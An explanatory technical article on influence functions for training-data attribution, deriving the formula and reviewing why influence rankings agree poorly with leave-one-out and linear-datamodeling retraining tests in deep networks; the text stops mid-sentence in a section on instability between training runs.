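# Why influence-function rankings correlate poorly with leave-some-out retraining in deep networks

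## What influence functions predict and how retraining tests them

An influence function estimates how a fitted statistical model would change if one example in its data counted slightly more or less. Machine-learning researchers use it for data attribution, which means tracing a model's prediction back to the training examples behind it. For a chosen test example, each training example's influence score is the predicted change in the model's loss on the test example (a measure of how wrong its prediction is) if that training example had been absent. A positive score means that the loss would rise, so the training example was helping. Sorting the training examples by score gives an influence ranking for that test example.

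The direct way to measure what a training example contributed is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs. An influence function instead estimates the effect from derivatives computed on one trained model. For linear regression and other models with convex losses, these estimates usually agree well with actual retraining. For deep networks, studies since 2020 have often found weak agreement, and in some experiments almost none. Explaining the gap requires examining both the formula's assumptions and what retraining measures, because neither method simply gives "the effect of removing an example".

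### Origins in statistics

The term "influence function" comes from robust statistics, the study of estimators that keep working when some of the data are bad. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what he called "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional". He treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and judged it by how fast its value moves when a little contamination enters at one point. The arithmetic mean does badly on this test because its response grows without limit as the contaminating point moves farther out, while the median's response stays bounded.

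Regression analysts had the more concrete aim of identifying which data points were driving a particular fit. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to the least-squares estimate. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, borrowed the influence function from robust statistics and used a version computed from the sample at hand. They worried that a fitted model may reflect the unusual features of a few cases more than the overall relationship between the variables. But Cook (1986) wrote that the influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnostics, since it relies on a functional of the true underlying distribution.

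Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to neural networks. They credit the central formula to Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, and note that the earlier problems were small. One of the 1980 experiments had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang showed how to compute the scores for much larger models, and used them to find mislabelled emails in a spam dataset and to build training images that flip a chosen prediction. They also compared the scores with retraining on several models, including one small convolutional network, and reported a close match.

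### The derivation

The training examples are z₁, …, zₙ. The loss on example z of a model with parameters θ is L(z, θ), and the average loss over the training set is R(θ). The loss includes any regularisation, such as weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Training produces θ̂, the parameters that minimise R.

Koh and Liang begin by giving one training example z a little extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

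At ε = 0, the minimiser is the trained model. At ε = −1/n, the extra term exactly cancels z's share of the average. This leaves the summed loss of the other n − 1 examples, divided by n, and its minimiser is the model one would get by training without z. Both models therefore lie on one curve, and the derivation approximates that curve by its tangent at ε = 0.

The tangent comes from the optimality condition. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

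∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε = 0. The first term gives the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂, multiplied by dθ/dε. The second gives ∇L(z, θ̂), plus a piece multiplied by ε, which vanishes. So

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z means moving ε from 0 to −1/n, and the predicted change in the parameters is that step multiplied by the slope:

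θ(−1/n) − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The chain rule turns a change in parameters into a change in the loss on a test example t:

influence score of z for t = (1/n) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The rightmost factor in the product, the training gradient, gives the direction and strength of z's pull on the parameters, and it is large when the model fits z badly. The inverse Hessian then rescales this pull according to the curvature of the training loss. It stretches the pull along flat directions, where moving the parameters barely changes the loss on the other examples, and shrinks it along steep ones. Finally, the test gradient converts the resulting movement into a rise or fall in the test loss.

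The middle factor, H⁻¹, can change whether a training example is scored as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influence scores for a test image of a 7 with and without H⁻¹. Without it, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. When they included H⁻¹, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

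Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. Koh and Liang measure the effect of adding weight to an example, so multiplying their quantity by −1/n gives the score used here. The review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows their convention, in which a positive value marks a harmful training example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. That paper also standardises the scores across the training set. Neither standardising nor dropping the factor 1/n changes the ranking, but flipping the sign reverses it.

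### What the derivation assumes

The notation θ(ε) is well defined only if each weighting of the data has exactly one best model, which strict convexity of the training loss guarantees. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) define a response function that maps ε to the minimiser. They assume a strongly convex objective and use the implicit function theorem to show that this function is differentiable at zero. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many global minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting point and the optimiser.

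The formula also needs H to have an inverse, and its derivation makes the stronger assumption that H is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are above zero). If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss is flat to second order in some direction and H has no inverse. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss curves downwards in some direction and θ̂ is not a minimum. A network's Hessian can have both zero and negative eigenvalues. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to every eigenvalue. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for their convolutional network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, used 0.001 for a small network trained without weight decay on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, after finding that the network's Hessian was singular.

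Damping can have a large effect. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001, the undamped inverse multiplies the training gradient by 10,000; with damping λ = 0.001, the multiplier is about 909. λ therefore limits how far the calculation can move the parameters in flat directions. Bae and colleagues show that damping amounts to a penalty on the squared distance from the trained parameters.

Influence functions also assume convergence, because the optimality condition requires the gradient of R at θ̂ to be zero. Practitioners routinely stop training before that point. Koh and Liang's convolutional network had not converged after 500,000 iterations, since another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. If training continues from such a model, the parameters change even when no examples have been deleted.

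Finally, the tangent has to stay close to the curve all the way from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n. With 50,000 training examples that step is tiny, but the change in the model depends on ε multiplied by H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), which can be sizeable for an unusual example whose gradient lies along a direction where the loss is nearly flat. Removing a group means taking such a step for every member at once. The chain rule adds a second linear approximation, of the test loss. The whole calculation also assumes that second derivatives exist, which is not true everywhere for ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink at zero.

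### A model with one parameter

Fitting a single parameter θ to the data 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − x)² illustrates the approximation. The best θ is the mean, 3. The gradient for each example is θ − x, or 2, 1 and −3, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. The predicted change in θ from removing an example is a third of its gradient. The true change is the mean of the two remaining numbers minus 3. The last two columns of the table add a test example at 3.5 with the same loss.

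| Example removed | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ | Influence score (test example at 3.5) | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +1.00 | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.50 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.50 | +0.50 | +1.88 |

This model has a unique optimum, a positive-definite Hessian and perfect convergence. Only the assumption of a small change fails, since each example is a third of the data. Each true parameter change is 1.5 times the predicted one because deleting an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. The curvature drops from 1 to 2/3, but the formula still uses 1 because the derivation dropped that term. For a mean of n numbers the factor is n/(n − 1), which is negligibly different from 1 when n is 50,000.

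The predicted order of the three changes is nevertheless perfect. Comparing rankings is a more lenient test than comparing magnitudes, because errors that preserve the order don't affect the result. Poor rankings in deep networks are therefore a more serious failure than inaccurate magnitudes, since a formula that understated every effect by the same proportion would still rank the examples correctly.

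The leniency has limits even here, and whether the ranking is correct depends on the test example. With the same model and data, the scores rank the three training examples correctly for a test example at 4 but not for the one at 3.5. According to the scores, removing 1 should lower the test loss at 3.5 the most, but it doesn't change the loss, while removing 2 lowers it. Removing 1 moves θ from 3 to 4, which is past the test example and just as far from it as before. A straight-line approximation cannot represent this overshoot.

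### The retraining test

To test influence scores, a researcher picks a test example and computes the scores, then retrains the model without some of the training examples. The resulting change in the test loss or in the model's output is called the retraining effect. The researcher then correlates the predicted effects with the measured ones. Leave-some-out retraining is the general term for removing single examples or groups, and it includes leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example at a time.

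Two correlation coefficients are common, and both range from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, and equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation with each value replaced by its rank, so only the order counts. For the test example at 3.5, the Pearson correlation between scores and true changes is 0.97 and the Spearman correlation is 0.5. Three points are far too few for a real test, but they show how the two coefficients can differ. The Pearson correlation is high because the formula gets the one large effect right, and that effect dominates the sum. The Spearman correlation is lower because the formula swaps two small effects, and swapping neighbouring ranks lowers it by the same amount whether the underlying values are large or small. Neither coefficient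 is affected by the factor of 1.5. Basu and colleagues argue that Spearman is often the better choice, since users of interpretability methods mostly want influential examples in the correct order of importance.

The result also depends on which training examples are compared. For a misclassified digit, Koh and Liang used the 500 training examples with the largest absolute scores to test logistic regression, and the top 100 to test the convolutional network. In one of their experiments, Basu and colleagues also retrained without the top 100, and added a second 100 from around the 30th percentile of the scores, where the scores are low and close together. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples chosen at random, one per retraining. The top examples are an easier test because their predicted effects are large and spread out, so a modest error may not change their order. The same error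 can scramble the order of examples with nearly equal scores.

Retraining can start from the initial parameters (a cold start) or continue from the trained parameters (a warm start), in both cases without the chosen examples. Koh and Liang retrained their convolutional network from a warm start for 30,000 steps. Basu and colleagues also used a warm start on Iris, training for 60,000 iterations and then retraining for 7,500. In a strictly convex model, the choice makes no difference once training has converged, because there is only one minimum. In a neural network, the two can reach different parameters. A warm start is the more natural counterpart to the influence-function derivation, which linearizes around the trained model. But finding out what the model would have been like had it never seen an example requires a cold start.

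Leave-one-out tests examine one small deletion at a time. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, a paper that introduces an attribution method of the same name, proposed a measure built on large deletions, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, and train on each.
2. Record the output of each retrained model on the test example.
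3. Predict the same outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in each subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, across subsets, between predicted and actual outputs, and average it over test examples.

Each influence score for the loss predicts the effect of removing one example, so one adds the scores of the examples left out. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set. They trained five models per subset and averaged the outputs, because training a network twice on the same data does not give the same model. They used the same 500 models for every test example, and the reported figure is an average over 2,000 test examples.

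Adding up scores assumes that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing its members. Park and colleagues note that influence functions already make this assumption, because a first-order approximation in the example weights is additive. The LDS tests this assumption far from ε = 0, with half the data removed.

The LDS compares two orderings of training subsets, while a leave-one-out Spearman correlation compares two orderings of individual training examples. The prediction for each subset is a sum of thousands of scores, so errors in individual scores can partly cancel. A score of 0.3 therefore means different things on the two measures, and an influence function can do better on one than on the other.

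## How well rankings matched retraining in the main experiments

### Logistic regression and one small network

In the first retraining checks on machine-learning datasets, influence functions predicted the results well. In 2017 Koh and Liang started with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits in ten classes. The model had 7,840 parameters, 55,000 training examples and a penalty on large weights, which made its loss strictly convex. For the 500 top-scored training examples, the predicted and measured changes in test loss matched closely, though Koh and Liang gave no correlation coefficient for this model. Predictions were also accurate when they replaced the exact inverse Hessian with a stochastic approximation that drew 50,000 training examples. With 5,000 draws, the approximation was noisier but still found the most influential examples.

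For a second linear model, a support vector machine, scores computed from the hinge loss greatly overestimated the effects of removal. The hinge loss is zero for examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin and rises linearly for the rest. Like ReLU, it has a kink, and its second derivative carries no information about how close an example lies to the kink. Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but computed the scores from a smoothed version of the loss. Over the 100 most influential examples, the Pearson correlation with retraining was 0.95, and with much heavier smoothing it was still 0.91.

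The one neural network in these checks had only 2,616 parameters. It was trained on a tenth of the MNIST training set because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. Although the network had not converged and its Hessian needed damping, the Pearson correlation over the 100 most influential examples was 0.86. Three years later, Basu and colleagues described this as one of the few cases where influence functions had been shown to work on a deep network.

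### Larger networks

Basu and colleagues tested whether that result held for other architectures. They trained six networks on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The smallest was Koh and Liang's network, which they left out on CIFAR-10 because its accuracy there was poor. LeNet, an early convolutional design, had about 44,000 parameters. The others were much deeper image classifiers from the VGG and ResNet families, and the number in each one's name is its number of layers.

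The main experiments used two test examples for each trained network, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each test example, the top 40 training examples were removed one at a time, and the network was retrained from a warm start for 6% of the original number of steps. Each value below is the Spearman correlation from 40 such retrainings, for networks trained with a weight decay of 0.001.

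| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test example | MNIST, median-loss test example | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test example | CIFAR-10, median-loss test example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

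Rankings matched retraining well for the small network, as they had in earlier work, but much less well for every other network on MNIST. Agreement was better on CIFAR-10, but the correlation for ResNet-50 was only 0.36 on the highest-loss test example and 0.09 on the median-loss one. Without weight decay, several of the correlations changed substantially, some rising and others falling.

The choice of coefficient affects how good the match looks. For LeNet on MNIST, the Pearson correlation on the highest-loss test example was 0.83, but the Spearman correlation was 0.51. By Pearson correlation alone, LeNet looks similar to Koh and Liang's network, which had 0.86. That network's ranking is good, judging by the 0.87 in the table, but its Pearson correlation alone could not have established this.

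Results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, were worse. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from several random initialisations, computed influence scores for five test examples, and found poor correlations with retraining. They also ran a test that used several test examples at once, which makes the result less dependent on one odd image, and got a Pearson correlation of 0.15 and a Spearman correlation of 0.11. A similar test of the small MNIST network, with eight test examples spread across four levels of loss, gave a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78.

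Their last experiment used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. They trained a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters until the correct class was among its five best guesses for 92.3% of test images. For two randomly chosen test images, a kit fox and a gila monster, they scored the influence of every training image. For each test image, they then removed the 50 highest-scoring training images one at a time and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) after each removal. Two epochs is about 5% of the original training, so the 100 removals took roughly as much training as five full runs. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the scores and the retraining results were below 0.15 for both test images.

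Some of the top-ranked images still looked sensible. Those for the kit fox included a red wolf, a basenji and a dingo, but also an iguana and an elephant. A list like this can look persuasive even when its order has little to do with what happens when the images are removed and the model is retrained.

Basu and colleagues doubted the retraining at this scale as much as the scores, and asked whether removing one image in 1.2 million could noticeably alter the model. As a check, they trained the original model for two more epochs on the full dataset. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The large fall must belong to the kit fox, because the gila monster's loss was only 0.081. Shifting the loss by the same amount in every retraining run would not change the correlation. But they also found that the retraining results varied widely, which can hide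 small effects. A correlation near zero could mean that the scores are wrong or that the measured effects are mostly noise, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

### What 40 retrainings can establish

All of these correlations come from small samples. Even if an influence ranking were unrelated to the retraining effects, the Spearman correlation over n examples would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). For n = 40 that is 0.16, so chance alone can produce values from about −0.3 to 0.3. Nine of the table's 20 values for the larger networks fall inside that range, so none of those nine is evidence of agreement on its own. On ImageNet, with n = 50, the standard deviation is 0.14. Unrelated rankings could easily give the low values seen there, but so could a true correlation of 0.4 for either test image.

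The usual approximate 95% confidence intervals support the same conclusion. The interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5 for ResNet-50 on MNIST, where the correlation was 0.22, and from about 0.77 to 0.93 for the small network, where it was 0.87. Those two networks clearly differ. But chance could easily produce the drop from 0.36 to 0.09 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, or any of the gaps among the five larger networks in the first MNIST column. An appendix by Basu and colleagues also hints at the scatter. When they trained LeNet on MNIST with four different optimisers, the Spearman correlation was 0.56 ± 0.11, although some of that spread may reflect real differences between the optimisers.

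Averages are more reliable than single entries. Across the five larger networks and both test examples, the mean Spearman correlation is 0.29 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10. If the rankings were unrelated and the ten correlations independent, each mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The actual standard deviation is probably somewhat larger, because pairs of entries share a trained network, but both means are still far above zero. They are also far below the small network's average of 0.85.

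Selecting the highest-scored examples can also lower the correlation by reducing the variation in scores, which statisticians call range restriction. A correlation depends on how much the scores vary as well as on how accurate they are. Suppose scores and retraining effects correlate at 0.7 across a whole training set, with a linear relationship and the same amount of error everywhere. Among examples whose scores have half the standard deviation of the full set, the correlation would be about 0.44, even though no individual prediction is less accurate. Range restriction could account for some of the low values for deep networks.

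Selecting the top examples can also raise a correlation, because influence scores may have long tails. In a hospital-readmission model that Koh and Liang studied, four training examples were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next. The top of such a distribution is more spread out than the whole. If its standard deviation were twice that of the whole, the same 0.7 would become 0.89. The small MNIST network fits this pattern. Basu and colleagues found that its scores agreed much less well with retraining for the closely spaced examples near the 30th percentile than for the top 100. For that network, at least, testing only the top examples makes influence functions look better than they are. Without the same comparison for the deeper networks, we can't tell whether selection raised or lowered their correlations.

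Koh and Liang's practice of selecting examples by absolute score can raise the correlation further, since the sample may contain both strongly helpful and strongly harmful examples. If it had 50 of each, a method that got every sign right but ordered the examples at random within each group would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.75. A high correlation on such a sample can therefore come largely from separating helpful examples from harmful ones, which is useful but easier than ranking the helpful examples among themselves.

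Despite these cautions, the contrast between the small network and the larger ones on MNIST holds. It is too big to be sampling error, and it appears for both test examples. Size may not be the only reason, because for large models Basu and colleagues used a stochastic approximation to the inverse Hessian that adds its own errors. The moderate agreement on CIFAR-10 also holds as an average, and repeated initialisations and several test examples give the weak CIFAR-100 result some support. The order of the larger networks is much less certain. The ImageNet test is best read as a failure to measure the effects of single images, so it doesn't show how good the scores are.

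### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Those experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and the standard test has since changed. The effect of removing a single example is hard to measure because training is random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a stable estimate for a single example may require an extremely large number of retrained models. It instead reports the LDS, which is measured by removing half the training data at a time.

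Wang and colleagues' closest counterpart to the earlier CIFAR-10 work is a ResNet-9, a smaller member of the ResNet family, trained on 3,072 images. They drew 100 random halves of this training set, trained 50 models on each, and averaged the LDS over 100 test images. Influence functions had an LDS of 0.25 with the baseline, EKFAC, a widely used approximation that treats each layer's curvature separately to make inverting it practical. The LDS was 0.6 when they computed the inverse more accurately and averaged the influence scores over several trained models. The averaging may account for part of that gap. Across many of their settings, which also include text and tabular data, the more accurate inverse with a single trained model gave an LDS of around 0.5.

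These values are not comparable with the leave-one-out correlations in the table, so an LDS of 0.25 for ResNet-9 does not mean worse agreement than 0.36 for ResNet-50. Still, 0.25 is low. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line fit explains, so at 0.25 the influence scores explain about 6% of the variation in the ranks of the retrained outputs. At 0.6 they explain 36%, which is much more but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

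ResNet-9 is also an awkward case for EKFAC, which needs extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers. Wang and colleagues saw a particularly large gain on this network from better inversion. They also tested plain fully connected networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The 0.25 figure should not be treated as typical of influence functions on images.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares EKFAC with a new method that avoids the Hessian, using a ResNet-9 of about two million parameters and 47,500 training images, nearly all of CIFAR-10. The test used 100 retrainings from scratch on random subsamples. EKFAC had a higher LDS than the new method when training data were plentiful, but a lower one when they were scarce. The scores also varied substantially across random seeds. The paper suggests as explanations that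 either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general fail to capture the true effect of individual training examples.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates how much retraining noise distorts the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It separates the variation in retrained models' outputs caused by the choice of training subset, which attribution scores are supposed to predict, from the variation caused by randomness in training on a fixed subset, which they cannot predict. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, training randomness produced 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. On two language tasks, the ratio was below 0.4.

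Noise of this size puts a ceiling on the score. With R training runs per subset, the expected correlation is the noise-free one multiplied by 1/√(1 + 3.43/R). The formula is for the Pearson version of the LDS, but Vary and colleagues found the Spearman version to be close to it in their tests. A perfect attribution method would score as follows:

| Training runs per subset | Highest expected score |
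|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.97 |

Park and colleagues used five runs per subset when they introduced the LDS. With a single run, a method whose noise-free score is 0.5 has an expected score of only about 0.24. A low LDS on CIFAR-10 can therefore result as much from too few retraining runs as from poor influence scores.

Using too few subsets also biases the result downwards, but with 100 subsets Vary and colleagues' correction is less than 0.01 for a score near 0.5. Chance variation is a greater concern, because for one test image and 100 subsets the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging over many test images reduces this variation less than it would if the images' results were independent, because all of them are evaluated on the same retrained models and one unusual training run can affect every image.

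Retraining noise cannot explain the low score of 0.25 that Wang and colleagues measured for EKFAC. They trained 50 models on each subset, so noise at the level in the formula would lower the score by only about 3%. Their training set was much smaller and its noise ratio may be different, but even a ratio three times as high would lower the score by only about 9%, from roughly 0.27 to 0.25. Nearly all of the shortfall must come from the influence scores or from using them to predict what happens when half the data are missing.

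## How training settings and test choices change the agreement

The larger image networks differ from one another in too many ways for a comparison to show why some influence rankings match retraining better than others. Basu and colleagues therefore also changed one setting at a time in small networks trained on Iris, a dataset of only 150 flowers. These networks have so few parameters that the researchers could compute and invert the Hessian exactly, so an approximate inverse cannot cause a mismatch. For each network, they took the test example with the highest loss and the top sixth of the training examples by influence score, at most 25 examples.

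### Weight decay

On Iris, a network with one hidden layer of five units had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between influence scores and retraining effects when trained with weight decay, and 0.508 without it. Sampling error cannot account for this gap, because with 25 examples the approximate 95% intervals are 0.93 to 0.99 with weight decay and 0.14 to 0.75 without it, although these intervals ignore variation between training runs. Without weight decay, the formula's predicted parameter changes were also much farther from the changes that retraining produced.

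One reason is that weight decay, as a penalty of c times the sum of squared weights, adds 2c to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, much as damping does. Unlike damping, which changes only the formula, weight decay also changes the loss that retraining minimises, so it changes both the prediction and the measurement.

*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) derives another reason for the disagreement in very wide two-layer networks trained with a squared-error loss. An influence score is proportional to the error on a training example when the network has trained on it, whereas the true effect of removal depends on the error when the network has not. A wide network with little regularisation fits almost every training example, so its error there is close to zero even if it would have been badly wrong without the example. Apart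 from a term that is usually small, the relative error of the score is at least m/(m + r), where r is the strength of the regularisation and m is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of similarities between training examples. As r shrinks to zero, this bound rises to 1, an error as large as the effect itself. However, the bound concerns the size of the scores, and shrinking them all by the same factor would not change their ranking. The regularisation also penalised distance from the initial weights rather than the size of the weights.

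Weight decay can improve the agreement, but too much can reduce it. In the small MNIST network, Basu and colleagues found poor agreement for every test example when they trained without weight decay, but the correlation began to fall once the weight-decay factor exceeded 0.01. In a deeper network, increasing the factor from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

For the larger image networks the effect depended on the dataset. These are the Spearman correlations for the highest-loss test example, with and without a weight decay of 0.001:

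| Network | MNIST, with | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Without weight decay, influence estimates agreed less well with retraining for all six networks on MNIST, but better for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This reversal is uncertain, because with 40 retrainings per correlation, a gap as large as ResNet-18's, the biggest of the three, would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test and training images may also differ between the two settings, because the highest-loss test example and the top 40 training examples depend on the trained network. Still, the correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 without weight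 decay are far above chance, so reasonable agreement doesn't require weight decay.

### Width and depth

Basu and colleagues next varied the size of the Iris networks. With one hidden layer, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width grew from 8 to 50 units. The correlation also fell as they added layers, and it had dropped markedly by a depth of eight. The decline with depth appeared with both activation functions they tried, ReLU and the smooth tanh.

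Their explanation is that the error of the first-order approximation grows with the network. As they added layers, the sizes of the predicted parameter changes matched the actual ones less well, particularly beyond five layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also rose, and they suggested that this higher curvature makes the approximation worse.

The mismatch in parameter changes is fairly direct evidence that the approximation fails, but the role of curvature is less clear. The formula already includes the Hessian. It leaves out how the curvature changes as the parameters move, which the largest eigenvalue at the trained parameters does not measure.

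Width by itself also doesn't make retraining effects unpredictable. Training a very wide network is nearly equivalent to kernel regression, in which each prediction is a weighted sum over the training examples and the effect of removing one example has an exact formula. Zhang and Zhang used that formula on two-layer networks with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units, trained to separate two classes. For the 40 most influential training examples, the Spearman correlation between the formula's predictions and actual retraining rose with width, from 0.93 to 0.97 on MNIST and from 0.86 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The formula accounts for the whole effect of removing an example, while ordinary influence scores include only the first-order part. At least in networks this shallow, any harm from width probably comes from the way influence functions calculate the effect.

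### The choice of examples

Agreement can also vary widely between test examples on the same trained network. For several high-loss test examples, Basu and colleagues retrained the small MNIST network with weight decay, leaving out each of the top 100 training examples one at a time. The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 (95% interval roughly 0.20 to 0.54) to 0.92 (roughly 0.88 to 0.95), so the difference is real. Results for one or two test examples are therefore a poor guide to a network's general behavior.

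The agreement seems to depend on the test example's loss. In nine of the 11 larger comparisons with weight decay, the Spearman correlation was lower for the median-loss test example than for the highest-loss one, and in one the two were equal. A plausible reason is that a badly predicted example usually has a larger gradient, so its loss changes more when the parameters change, which makes the effects of retraining easier to distinguish from noise. Loss can't explain all of the variation, since the test examples whose correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 all had high losses.

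Agreement with retraining also depends on which training examples are compared. The small MNIST network's scores were less reliable near the 30th percentile than at the top. Basu and colleagues similarly found, over several random initialisations, that the network's highest-scored examples agreed with retraining at every sample size, while its lowest-scored examples agreed poorly. So a short list of influential examples can be trustworthy even if the order of the rest is not.

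Zhang and Zhang found that influence scores have larger relative errors for training examples in sparse regions of the data, where few others resemble them. A formula can still rank such an example near the top, even if it badly understates the example's effect, because unusual examples often have large effects.

### The challenge to the findings on width and depth

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times. They varied width and depth in networks with and without weight decay. They also tested stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters from different points in training, and Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over parameters instead of single values. They found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation for any type of network, using an analysis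 of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the scatter within the groups would produce.

They attributed the conflict with Basu and colleagues' result to that study's lack of statistical testing. With 25 training examples per correlation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.82 and 0.56 about one time in twelve. But Basu and colleagues also reported that the correlation fell consistently across the widths in between, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

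A non-significant test does not rule out an effect. An ordinary analysis of variance also ignores the order of the groups, so it can miss a steady trend that a regression on width would detect.

A bigger limitation is that Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed the influence scores from that layer alone. With the other layers frozen, the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a logistic regression on fixed inputs, so its loss is convex regardless of how many layers come before it. The experiment therefore removed the non-convexity that was thought to make large networks difficult. Epifano and colleagues also selected the 40 training examples with the highest training loss rather than the highest influence scores. The result is good evidence that width and depth matter little for last-layer influence on Iris, but it does not refute a claim about whole networks.

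The paper's evidence on curvature is inconsistent. According to the text, the largest eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth while the correlation did not fall, which would undercut the curvature explanation. But the caption of the corresponding figure reports no significant difference in the eigenvalue.

On larger data, the study's results were much closer to the earlier results. The models were a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, and each experiment was repeated ten times. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and agreement fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

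Epifano and colleagues blamed the validation procedure for such failures, starting with the Spearman correlation. Its absolute value was about 0.85 for both an Iris network and the small MNIST network. But when they plotted the predicted and actual changes in test loss, with training examples ordered by predicted effect, the two sets of values nearly coincided for the Iris network, ignoring scale, and were far apart for the MNIST network.

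A rank correlation ignores magnitudes, so a high Spearman correlation doesn't prove that the magnitudes are accurate, as the two plots show. The plots don't help explain low correlations, because a low value means the order itself is wrong.

The other criticism concerned retraining from the trained parameters. During retraining, the loss on the test example settled smoothly in the Iris network but jumped sharply in the small MNIST network. Epifano and colleagues took the jumps as a sign that the model had left its original minimum, in which case the influence function would no longer describe the retrained model. That is possible, but the loss on a single example can also jump when an optimiser takes large steps around the same minimum. The MNIST network was also the one whose scores agreed with retraining, so such jumps evidently don't always prevent agreement.

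They said they could not determine where or why the validation procedure breaks down, but suggested that the answer lies in the growing size of models and datasets. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, summarise them as attributing part of the fragility to the evaluation's design, which seems a fair reading.

### Instability between training runs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, asked whether the scores stay the same after retraining the same network. They trained small convolutional networks with weight decay on two easy tasks. One was telling handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, and the other was telling As from Bs in CoMNIST, a similar dataset. Each task had roughly 1,000 training and 200 test examples.

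They compared leave-one-out retraining and influence functions, with an exactly inverted Hessian, against several methods that need no Hessian:

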